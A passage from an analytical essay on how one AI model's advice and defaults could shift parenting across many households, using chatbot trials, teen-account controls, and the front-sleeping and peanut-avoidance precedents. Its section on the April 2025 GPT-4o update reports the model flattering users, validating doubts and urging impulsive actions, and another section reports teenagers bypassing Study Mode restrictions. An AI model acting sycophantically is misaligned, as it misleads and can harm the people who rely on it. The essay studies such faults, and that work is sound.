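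The three-quarters figure doesn't show that three-quarters of parents would follow the hypothetical update. In the hobby group, 59.5 percent also reported following advice, so much of the total may reflect how readily people say yes to such a question. Someone who follows one suggestion may also ignore several others. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), users of a chatbot built to improve their sleep followed a median of 48 percent of its recommendations, and users of a simpler chatbot followed 37 percent.

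Nobody in the British trial received the opposite advice. If a man went to bed earlier after GPT-4o suggested it, he may have intended to do so anyway. To measure the model's influence, researchers would have to give two similar groups opposite answers to the same question and compare what each group did. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests they weren't only reporting existing plans. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so this is a correlation.

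Twenty minutes may also understate the influence of a chatbot that someone uses every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent and useful participants found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. The paper also cites an experiment by Landes and others (2026) in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. A model might therefore persuade few mothers by just stating that the walk is neglect, but could persuade more by giving a page of plausible reasons.

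People who follow this advice don't seem to gain much from it. In the British trial, those who had discussed a personal subject felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people who discussed emotional issues with AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a purpose-built well-being app did better, with more positive feelings but no reduction in negative ones. These trials measured how users felt, but none recorded the well-being of children, who are also affected by the advice their parents follow.

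### What parents do at home

Most research on parents and chatbots doesn't measure what parents do. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of studies on language models in family education, lists findings such as parents' concerns, how usable a design was and whether a model's analysis matched an expert's. *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children* (Zhang, Leung and colleagues, 2026) studied whether parents of autistic children found a chatbot workable and acceptable, without a comparison group. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety* randomly assigned 124 parents to the chatbot or the hotline, but measured the parents' anxiety and depression.

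The exceptions are trials of structured parenting programmes. *Effectiveness of a universal digital–human parenting intervention in promoting early childhood development* describes a trial in central China that assigned 21 preschool classes to either a waiting list or a chatbot-led course lasting two and a half months, with group sessions run by teachers and social workers. The main outcomes were how much caregivers did to stimulate their children's early learning and whether they used violence. *Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru* describes a trial that enrolled 2,461 pairs of caregivers and young children across 164 communities and compared a parenting chatbot with home visits and with no added service. An AI system chose which advice to send, but experts had written all of it. Both trials test a planned programme with approved content, which is very different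 from a single answer by a general chatbot whose standard has just changed.

An older study shows why it matters to measure what parents do, not just ask whether advice was useful. According to *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Using a Digital Conversational Agent (Chatbot)*, a review of parenting chatbots, 91 percent of participants in a study by Mason and others reported using skills they had learned from the chatbot within three months. But the study found only a small improvement on a scale of parenting practices, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). With about 150 parents, it could have missed a modest effect, but the improvement it measured was much smaller than the 91 percent figure suggests.

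No published study appears to test whether parents treat their children differently after a general-purpose chatbot changes its standard.

### Advice that parents can check

The mother who hears that the walk is neglect can ignore the answer, ask her son's paediatrician, ring her own mother or try another chatbot. In the Lurie Children's survey, half of the parents said they always double-check AI parenting advice before following it, 41 percent sometimes do and 9 percent never do. But 31 percent had at some point followed AI advice over their own instincts. The same parent could easily do both, checking the dose of a fever medicine but following the AI's bedtime advice against their instincts.

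Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, so a second chatbot is a weaker check on a chatbot's advice than a paediatrician or a grandmother. But in *Beyond Judgment* (2026), a survey of 107 mothers, some turned to chatbots when they expected relatives to criticise how they looked after their children. Others did so late at night or when a partner was away. Most still valued emotional warmth from people more. The mothers who feared criticism more often lived in joint family households, so some may live with a grandmother who has a different view and never ask her.

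### Defaults that need no persuasion

A default can change what a family does without changing the parents' standards. OpenAI's teen version switches on automatically, so a change to its homework rules can alter how a fifteen-year-old does her homework before either parent knows about it. Her father may still think that quick answers are fine.

No public figure shows how many families link accounts or change the settings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* and InfoCom cover OpenAI's first figures on teenage use, but neither gives the share of accounts that are linked. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues, based on experience with social media, that most families get little out of such controls, which they find confusing or never switch on, but it gives no figure.

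Indirect evidence suggests that take-up of parental controls is low. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents for the Pew Research Center. While 64 percent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51 percent of parents thought their teenager did, and about three in ten weren't sure. Roughly four in ten parents had never discussed chatbots with their teenager. A parent who doesn't know about an account is unlikely to link to it. But the survey took place in the weeks around the launch of the controls, so awareness may have grown since.

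If few parents change the settings, the company's defaults apply in most homes, but teenagers can get around them. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that a "Show me the answer" option lets teenagers skip the tutoring in Study Mode, and that deleting a prefix lets them escape study hours set by their parents. Test accounts registered as adults never moved to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13. Study Mode also seems to have limited reach. According to OpenAI figures reported by InfoCom, a little over 180,000 teenagers used it in a week when nearly 1.2 million used the visualisation tool. Since the service has at least that many teenage users, at most about 16 percent of them used Study Mode that week.

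OpenAI's best evidence that a default alters behaviour is that teenagers paused or ended the conversation within five minutes after nearly half of its break reminders. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, but many conversations end within five minutes anyway. Measuring the reminders' effect requires comparing these conversations with similar ones where no reminder appeared.

### One message to a parent

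A parent doesn't have to ask a question to receive an alert, and needs little persuasion to act on it. A mother who reads that her daughter may be harming herself will very probably do something that evening. She also learns that her daughter has been confiding in a chatbot, and only 18 percent of the parents in the Pew survey were comfortable with teenagers getting emotional support or advice that way. She may take away the phone as well as call a doctor.

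Alerts reach far fewer families than defaults do. If one teenager in 1,000 crosses the company's threshold in a year, that is 1,000 teenagers among a million teenage accounts. If 10 percent of them have linked a parent, 100 families get an alert, and if 60 percent have, 600 do. Common Sense Media's tests suggest that alerts can also fail to arrive, though OpenAI disputes the tests. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it has sent or what parents did next, so nobody outside the company can say how often an alert helped or started a needless argument.

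### From a million households to one changed habit

The reach of changed advice is a product of several shares. In this invented example, a million households with young children use one model, and an update makes it stricter about supervision. The number that change their conduct within a year is

households × share who ask × share who get a stricter answer × share who act differently because of it.

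Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000,000 households ask about supervision, half of those get a stricter answer than the old version would have given, and a fifth of those do something different as a result. Then 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5,000 households change what they do. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Middle value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
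| Share who ask about supervision | 5% | 1%: 1,000 households | 20%: 20,000 households |
| Share of those who get a stricter answer | 50% | 25%: 2,500 households | 100%: 10,000 households |
| Share of those who act differently | 20% | 5%: 1,250 households | 40%: 10,000 households |

The share who ask affects the result most, because doubling any share doubles the result and this one has the widest plausible range, twentyfold. The range is wide because surveys find that asking for behaviour advice is common, but supervision is only a small part of that advice. The share who act changes the result eightfold. Its high value of 40 percent is well below the 75.6 percent in the British trial because it excludes parents who would have done the same anyway. Its low value is closer to a guess, since no study has measured it. If that value were 1 parent in 200, the share who act would affect the result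 more than the share who ask.

With all three at their low values, 125 of the million households change, and with all three at their high values, 80,000 do, or 8 percent. On these assumptions, a single update to advice would leave most households' standards unchanged. However, the 5,000 families in the middle case would all move in the same direction, and some of their children would lose a walk they could safely have had.

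The formula counts only parents who ask a chatbot. A father who has never used one may stop the walk because two neighbours have stopped theirs. A parent who reads similar answers for years may also come to accept a view that a single answer would not have convinced her of. Either effect would raise the total, but there is little evidence on how large either one is.

### A trial with two versions of the model

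A developer could use its own records to count how many parents ask about supervision, but it would need an experiment to find the share who act differently when the model changes. It would invite parents who ask about supervision to join a study, then randomly keep half of them on the old version for three months and give the other half the new one. Every week, independent researchers would ask both groups how their children had got to school each day. They wouldn't mention the chatbot, so that parents didn't feel pressed to say they had followed its advice. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) used a similar method to study diet, with participants logging their meals every day for seven weeks while they used a nutrition chatbot.

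Such a trial could be quite small. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two shares that average p, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

16 × p(1 − p)/d² families.

In the middle case above, one in ten of the parents who ask would act differently. If half of their children walked alone under the old version and 40 percent did under the new one, about 400 families in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the developer instead enrolled users at random, most would never ask about supervision, so the difference would shrink to half a percentage point and each group would need about 160,000 users.

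To detect the influence of neighbours, the developer could release the new version first in some randomly chosen towns, and the researchers could survey parents there whether or not they used the model. In both designs, parents should also rate a few written cases, including the eight-year-old's walk, on a scale from "no concern" to "child in need of protection". If parents' behaviour changed but their ratings didn't, they would be complying with a standard they hadn't adopted, and they might quickly allow the walks again if the model were later corrected. If the ratings changed too, some parents would probably keep the stricter standard after the developer withdrew it.

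## Two uniform parenting rules that proved wrong

Long before chatbots, childcare manuals and medical bodies could change what parents did in millions of homes, and two of the rules they spread proved wrong. From the 1950s, doctors and books increasingly told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Around 2000, official bodies in Britain and the United States told parents of allergy-prone babies to avoid giving them peanuts until age three. Researchers have since worked out how each rule spread, how the mistake was discovered and what happened after the advice changed.

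### How front sleeping became common advice

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is the sudden death of a baby under one that remains unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the scene and a review of the medical history. In 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, reported that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated lay face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. The report led to a short-lived campaign against front sleeping. In 1945 a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces with blankets or a rubber sheet and found that the oxygen they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also objected that the suffocation theory made parents blame themselves.

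Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, recount this history and trace the later advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of them favoured putting babies to sleep on the back or side. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, the best-known manual of the period, recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. By 1958 Spock was arguing that a baby on his back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of his head. Many other authors repeated these arguments.

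The worry about head shape had some basis, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies who sleep on their backs inhale vomit more often. They describe the case for front sleeping as extrapolated from untested theory. The advice was never unanimous. Many books also accepted side or back sleeping, and in 1966 one author dismissed front sleeping as an "American fashion" that carried a risk of suffocation.

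The British studies in the review show how many parents adopted the practice and later dropped it.

| Place and period | Healthy babies who slept on their front | Babies who died who slept on their front |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1958–61 | 11% | 25% |
| Northern Ireland, 1965–67 | 4% | 7% |
| Several UK areas, 1976–79 | 25% | 42% |
| Avon, 1987–89 | 58% | 93% |
| Avon, after local warnings | 28% | 81% |
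| Three English regions, 1993–95 | 3% | 16% |

The studies recorded sleeping position in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. Front sleeping was even more common in the United States, where 72 percent of the healthy babies in a 1978–79 study slept that way.

### Evidence that nobody combined

The first two studies in the table compared babies who had died with living babies from the same area. Gilbert and colleagues pooled them and found an odds ratio of 2.93 for front against back sleeping. Because such deaths are rare, this means that babies on their fronts were about three times as likely to die. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the size of the risk was very uncertain, but chance was an unlikely explanation. By their account, there was statistically significant evidence of harm by 1970, and even someone who thought it too weak to change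 the advice should have wanted more studies quickly.

Nobody pooled the results at the time. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted his own finding because it was significant for babies' usual position but not for the position in which parents found them. In the United States, Bergman found that 85 percent of the dead babies in a large study had been on their fronts, but claimed without comparison figures that this was normal in the community. Several teams collected data on sleeping position during the 1970s and early 1980s, yet no study of it appeared between 1970 and 1986. The first overview came out in 1988.

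Front sleeping also became harder to study as it spread. Parents who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as better living conditions. Suppose that front sleeping triples the risk of death, and that in better-off families 0.5 babies per 1,000 would die if they slept on their backs and 1.5 if they slept on their fronts. In poorer families, 1.5 per 1,000 would die if they slept on their backs. If only the better-off families follow the advice to put babies on their fronts, both groups lose 1.5 babies per 1,000, and front sleeping looks harmless.

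Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. In studies published before the advice changed, the pooled odds ratio for front against back sleeping was 2.95. In those published afterwards, when the families who still used the front position were more often at high risk, it was 6.91. Other explanations are possible, since bereaved parents may have been reluctant to report a position that doctors now warned against. But if the effect was real, the popularity of advice can make its harm harder to detect, even when many families don't follow it.

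### Places with other habits

Some populations had never adopted front sleeping. *Sudden infant death syndrome in Hong Kong* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 1989) reported 21 SIDS deaths among 70,519 births in a year, or 0.3 per 1,000, compared with roughly 2 to 4 per 1,000 in many Western countries. Parents there traditionally put babies on their backs to avoid suffocation, the danger that Woolley had dismissed. Of the 16 babies who died and whose parents gave interviews, 7 had usually slept on their fronts, compared with 2 of 32 living babies.

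The gap between Hong Kong and the West had other possible causes. None of the mothers of the 16 babies smoked, for example, and Lee and colleagues thought crowded homes might help by giving babies more stimulation. The comparison within Hong Kong avoids some of these problems but rests on very few deaths. The two comparisons had different weaknesses, but both pointed to sleeping position.

Dutch cot deaths rose and fell with front sleeping, which makes an unrelated cause less likely. According to Robinson (2003), in *The Politics of Cot Death*, Dutch paediatricians heard the case for front sleeping at a congress in Vienna in 1971, the press repeated it the following year, and mothers stopped putting babies to sleep on their backs. By 1986 the cot death rate had tripled. A much-publicised lecture in October 1987 warned of a possible link, and parents began to switch back. De Jonge, Burgmeijer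 and colleagues (1993), in *Sleeping position for infants and cot death in The Netherlands 1985-91*, report that registered cot deaths fell from 1.04 per 1,000 births in 1986 to 0.44 in 1991.

In 1972, after seven babies died in day nurseries, East Germany's health ministry issued a guideline against putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The practice was then spreading in West Germany. Vennemann, Fischer and colleagues (2006) found in *Prevention of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) due to an active health monitoring system* that SIDS was much less common in the East before reunification. A central authority had made the right rule for a whole country nearly twenty years before most others did, and the West missed the chance to learn from the difference between the two rates.

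Comparing countries can mislead too. *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012* reports that Japan's SIDS rate was low in the 1980s and later rose, although 89 percent of Japanese babies in one study slept on their backs in the late 1990s.

### From one English county to national campaigns

In Britain, Fleming and colleagues exposed the mistake through a study they began in the county of Avon in 1987, which compared each baby who died with two others from the same neighbourhood. Babies who slept on their fronts were almost ten times as likely to die as those who slept on their backs. In *The accidental epidemiologist*, Fleming (2018) recalls that he had suspected heavy wrapping, overheating and infection. He added questions about sleeping position because an Australian paediatrician, Susan Beal, kept insisting that it mattered, and he thought her idea would be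 easy to disprove.

An audience of scientists, doctors and bereaved parents was highly sceptical of the results in April 1989, and the team spent months looking for an error. Sceptical reviewers then delayed publication by more than a year. Meanwhile, the team kept its promise to share the results with the families, midwives and health visitors who had helped, holding small meetings around Avon in the summer and autumn of 1989. Parents changed their babies' sleeping position straight away. Fleming recalls that by late autumn he couldn't find any babies who routinely slept on their fronts for his next study. He may be overstating the change, since the published figure was 28 percent, but that was still less than half the earlier share.

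*Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained by changes in sleeping position?* compared the fall in deaths with what the change in sleeping position should have produced. The reasoning can be written as

average death rate = b × [1 + p(R − 1)],

where b is the death rate among babies who don't sleep on their fronts, p is the share who do, and R is how many times likelier those babies are to die. Avon's rate was 3.5 per 1,000 when p was 58 percent, and its data imply that R was about 9. That makes b about 0.62. When p fell to 28 percent, the formula gives a new rate of about 2.0 per 1,000, the same figure that the study expected. The actual rate was 1.7, so the change in sleeping position could account for nearly all of the fall.

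When the first Avon study finally appeared in July 1990, critics called its advice dangerous. Fleming's team could answer that a whole county had already changed its practice, with no ill effects that they had seen. A group in New Zealand had similar findings. At the end of 1991, the British government launched a national campaign, Back to Sleep, after the television presenter Anne Diamond lost her son to cot death and pressed ministers to act. The campaign used prime-time television, newspapers and leaflets in health centres. According to Fleming, cot deaths fell from around 1,600 a year to fewer than 500, and the usual winter peak did not return.

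The national correction came about 21 years after the 1970 evidence, but deaths then fell within months. Gilbert and colleagues report that SIDS fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries as front sleeping declined.

### Estimating the deaths

To estimate how many babies in England and Wales died because of the advice, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that without it the SIDS rate after the first month of life would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the campaign. For each year they counted the deaths above that level:

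excess deaths = births × (actual rate − 0.6 per 1,000).

Excess deaths from 1974, when SIDS came into routine use as a recorded cause of death, to 1991 totalled 11,000, or nearly 12 babies a week. The estimated excess in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia was 50,000 or more.

Gilbert and colleagues call the British figure a crude estimate. It attributes the whole difference to sleeping advice, though other causes of SIDS may also have changed. With roughly 650,000 births a year, raising the assumed baseline by 0.1 per 1,000 would lower the total by about 1,200. The baseline looks reasonable, because the Avon figures independently imply a rate of about 0.6 if no baby slept on its front. It is less certain that a review in 1970 would have prevented all these deaths, because doctors would have had to accept it, and parents hear about it, almost immediately.

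### Peanuts withheld until the age of three

The second rule came from official bodies. In 1998 the UK Department of Health, concerned that peanut allergy was increasing, advised that babies with a family history of allergic disease avoid peanuts until age three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants in 2000, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025).

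This rule, too, rested mostly on a plausible theory. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* explains that clinicians thought children who weren't exposed to a food wouldn't become allergic to it. Later research suggested instead that eating peanuts early leads the immune system to tolerate them.

How many parents followed the advice is unclear. The best indication is a comparison by Du Toit and others, summarised in *Moving Complementary Feeding Forward*, in which at least half of British infants aged 8 to 14 months ate no peanut protein. The official advice concerned only babies at higher risk, so either the rule had spread well beyond the families it was meant for, or British parents rarely gave babies peanuts anyway.

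The same comparison exposed the mistake. In the mid-2000s, British researchers noticed that peanut allergy seemed far more common among Jewish children in Britain than in Israel. Because both groups were Jewish, ancestry was less likely to explain the gap. According to *Research Advancements in Peanut Proteins*, 73 of 3,943 children in the UK had the allergy (1.85 percent), compared with 8 of 4,657 in Israel (0.17 percent). Israeli parents commonly gave their babies Bamba, a puffed peanut snack, and infants' median intake there was 7.1 grams of peanut protein a month.

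The children were aged 4 to 18, so the oldest were born about a decade before the official British advice. The advice therefore can't have caused the whole difference. Climate, other foods or medical practice might also have differed between the countries. The comparison gave researchers good reason to test feeding children peanuts early, but it couldn't show that doing so would prevent allergy.

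### The LEAP trial

The test was a trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015. Its investigators enrolled 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and excluded 76 others whose skin already reacted strongly to peanut. They randomly assigned the enrolled babies to eat 6 grams of peanut protein a week or to avoid peanuts, in both cases until age five. Random assignment removed the healthy adopter problem, because parents didn't choose their baby's group.

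The avoidance rule was wrong for the high-risk babies it was meant to protect. *Complementary Feeding* reports that 17.2 percent of the avoidance group had a peanut allergy at age five, compared with 3.2 percent of the group that ate peanuts. Eating peanuts therefore reduced allergy by about 80 percent, preventing one case for every seven babies. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* reports that among babies with no skin reaction at the start, 14 percent of the avoidance group and 2 percent of the peanut group had an allergy. Among those with a mild reaction, who seemed to have the most reason to avoid peanuts, the figures were 35 percent and about 10 percent.

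Britain had withdrawn its advice in 2009 for lack of evidence, and the American Academy of Pediatrics also dropped its own, but dropping the advice to avoid peanuts was not the same as recommending them. In the United States, that recommendation came in 2017, when an expert committee convened by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases advised giving babies peanut foods from 4 to 6 months, with testing first for those at the highest risk. This was 17 years after the American advice to avoid peanuts, but only two years after the trial.

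### A slower and less certain recovery

Parents and doctors changed their practice more slowly on peanuts than on sleeping position. Allergic Living reports that only 29 percent of American paediatricians fully followed the new peanut guidance in 2020. In a 2022 survey, 17 percent of parents had introduced peanut before seven months and about 59 percent by the first birthday. Laying a baby on its back takes no preparation, but feeding peanut to a baby with eczema may require an allergy test and may be frightening, especially for parents who have heard for years that peanuts are dangerous.

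*Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used health records from American primary care clinics to see whether allergy became less common. Among children who entered the records before the new guidelines, 0.79 percent were diagnosed with peanut allergy by age three. The share fell to 0.53 percent after the first guidelines and 0.45 percent after the fuller 2017 guidelines, a total fall of 43 percent.

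If early peanuts prevent 80 percent of cases, as the trial's results suggest, the guidance could explain the whole 43 percent fall only if about 54 percent (0.43/0.8) of the children who would have become allergic switched from late to early peanuts. That looks high given the survey, since some of the 59 percent who had peanuts by their first birthday would have had them without the guidance. High-risk families may have followed the advice more closely than others, but the study didn't record what anyone ate.

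Diagnoses of milk allergy also fell by about 45 percent, although the 2017 guidelines were about peanuts. Hugh Sampson, an allergy specialist who supports early introduction, told Allergic Living that better diagnosis may explain part of the decline. He added that two larger and more rigorous studies, in Australia and Sweden, found no significant fall in peanut allergy after similar changes. LEAP is strong evidence that the old rule was wrong for high-risk babies, but it is still uncertain how much the new rule has reduced allergy across a whole country.

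### What the exceptions and the campaigns contributed

In both cases, critics of monoculture can point to families who had not adopted the rule. Parents in Hong Kong and Israel weren't trying to test anything, but their habits became evidence once somebody compared the results, much as the differences between strict and lenient caseworkers did. Evidence also came from within the UK, as the two studies behind the 1970 finding were from London and Northern Ireland, where most parents still used other positions.

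But front sleeping remained common advice for almost two decades after the evidence against it was published, because nobody combined the studies and few people looked for more. Families who did things differently had made that evidence possible, but someone still had to observe the differences, as in Hedden and Raghavan's model of learning.

Defenders of a single standard can point to the back-sleeping campaigns, which show that authorities could reach nearly every new parent once they accepted the evidence. NICHD's *Campaign History* describes how this US government institute and its partners started a campaign in 1994, sending announcements to 6,700 radio stations and 1,000 television stations and materials to every hospital with a newborn nursery. The message later appeared on nappies and cereal boxes. The share of American babies sleeping on their backs rose from 17 percent in 1993 to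 72 percent in 2007. Back sleeping is now a uniform rule too, and it has saved many lives.

The campaigns also spread a smaller mistake. In 1992, American parents were advised to put babies to sleep on their backs or sides, and the Surgeon General repeated this advice in 1994. Researchers then found that side sleeping was riskier than back sleeping, and in 1996 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the back alone. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) puts the added risk at about 36 percent. This correction, too, reached some families later than others. By 1997, research had shown that African American mothers were less likely to put babies to sleep on their backs, and health officials began separate campaigns for their communities.

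### How far the precedents apply to chatbots

Both rules rested on factual claims, and no family wanted a higher risk of cot death or allergy, so evidence could settle which practice was better. Evidence can't settle the threshold or the value in a rule about walking to school.

The outcomes were also easy to count. Countries register deaths, and doctors can test a five-year-old for peanut allergy, but a child who becomes less confident because his parents drove him everywhere doesn't appear in any register. Researchers are most likely to discover a mistaken parenting rule if it caused something they could measure. Other rules may have done harm that nobody noticed, so these two cases can't show how often uniform advice is wrong or how often people correct it.

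Finally, the advice was public and dated. Gilbert and colleagues could use a library to find that Spock had changed his mind between 1955 and 1956, and other researchers could compare his reasons with published studies. A chatbot gives its advice in private conversations, and its answer about the same walk may change without a new published edition to record it.

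## How mistakes in a model update are found and reversed

One model's mistakes may be harder to detect than those of many officials, depending largely on whether they are sudden and obvious or gradual and small.

### Five days in April 2025

The best-documented sudden fault came from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

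The fault came from training, in which a model writes replies, the company scores them on several measures, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. This update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that, because users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, the changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

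The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

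VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives soon complained. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not working as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, whereas New York's faulty rule of evidence remained in place for more than four years after Ms. Valmonte's case began.

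The speed of the repair supports the argument for a single standard. But the user trial gives reason to doubt that testing would catch a bad parenting standard. It compared people on the new version with people on the old one, and it produced the wrong result because it measured whether they liked the replies. A mother who is already strict may well like a chatbot that calls her neighbours neglectful. The flattery was also easy to recognise, because praise for a terrible idea is obviously absurd. An overcautious warning about an eight-year-old near traffic would be harder to recognise as a mistake because it sounds responsible.

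A rollback also fixes only the model. OpenAI's planned improvements included tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase before some releases and a commitment to let behaviour problems block a launch. None addressed people who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

### Fewer hotline numbers

Hardly any teenager could have noticed a change in ChatGPT's replies around the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The evidence comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The group had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, so it could send the same prompts again after the launch. Three psychiatrists had selected 201 mental-health prompts that called for a referral to crisis help, and testers checked whether each reply named a hotline.

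| Subject of the prompts | Replies naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The share of replies to these prompts that ended with a question also fell, from 28 percent before the launch to 2 percent after it. The earlier questions were often safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment.

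The teen version did better on one measure, the share of replies that told the teenager to involve a trusted adult, which rose from 87 to 94 percent. The share that pointed to any professional help fell only slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. OpenAI may have wanted to steer teenagers towards people they know, which its teen principles encourage. That suits many families, but the testers also played a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father, and a girl like her may need the hotline number more.

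Common Sense Media acknowledges that it ran the two rounds of testing one after the other, so a change in the underlying model, rather than the teen settings, could have caused the difference. The OpenAI Foundation also partly funds its testing institute, as the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) noted, though OpenAI had no say over the findings. Inactive parental controls, which OpenAI raised as an objection, could explain missing alerts but would not obviously affect whether a reply contains a hotline number.

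If the drop was a mistake, outsiders took seven weeks to report it, and they could do so only because they had a record of the old answers. A teenager who got no hotline number could not have known that ChatGPT would have given one in July.

### When silence looks like good news

A missing alert is even harder to notice, because a parent who receives nothing can't tell whether the teenager is fine, the accounts haven't finished linking or the system has failed. OpenAI suggested that a technical issue may have delayed some of the messages in the tests, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

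Besides the new accounts that produced no alerts, Common Sense Media tested accounts that testers used for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account, and psychiatrists judged that 541 of them warranted crisis help. The parent's account received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted help. Two alerts came, both within an hour of testing on the subject. Four alerts are too few to show a trend, but the later two met OpenAI's one-hour target. In November 2025, Common Sense Media had waited between 24 and more than 48 hours for alerts.

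Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* describes those earlier delays and collects experts' reactions from the week of the launch. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, complained that the product had no accountability mechanism. He asked how many conversations OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. He also thought the company should have tried the new alerts on a smaller group and measured whether teenagers did better, not only whether the flags were accurate. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders, favoured the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers relies on parents, though she accepted that some parents contribute to the problem.

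Her support and Golin's doubts are compatible because an alert can help most families and harm a few. Only someone who follows both groups afterwards can tell whether the threshold is right.

### A father in San Francisco

Some mistakes are obvious only to the person accused. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Two days later Google closed his account. It also reported him to the American clearing house for such material. The New York Times reported the case in August 2022, calling him Mark.

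Mark appealed through an online form and explained his son's infection, and Google turned him down within days. The police examined his case and found that no crime had occurred. The investigator had struggled to reach him because his email address and phone number had belonged to the closed account. Mark appealed again with the police report, without success. When the newspaper published its story, about a year and a half after he took the photographs, Google still stood by its decision.

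Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the closures were wrong. If 1 percent were, about 2,700 people were in a position like Mark's. They lived in different places, didn't know about one another and had a strong reason to keep quiet, so they were unlikely to complain together the way GPT-4o users did. The newspaper found a second father, in Houston, with a very similar story.

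In 2025, Instagram and Facebook users reported that Meta had wrongly banned them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC about bans, and a petition drew more than 27,000 signatures. Meta admitted to a technical error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. When the BBC raised three cases with the company's press office, Meta restored the accounts. The petition shows how many people were angry, but some signatories may have deserved their bans or never been banned. The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of the number of mistakes if appeals succeed only after a journalist contacts the company.

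OpenAI's alerts and police referrals could go wrong in the same way. A fifteen-year-old drafting a violent short story may know at once that the company has misread her, but neither she nor her parents can tell whether it has misread many others too.

### Adults taken for teenagers, and teenagers for adults

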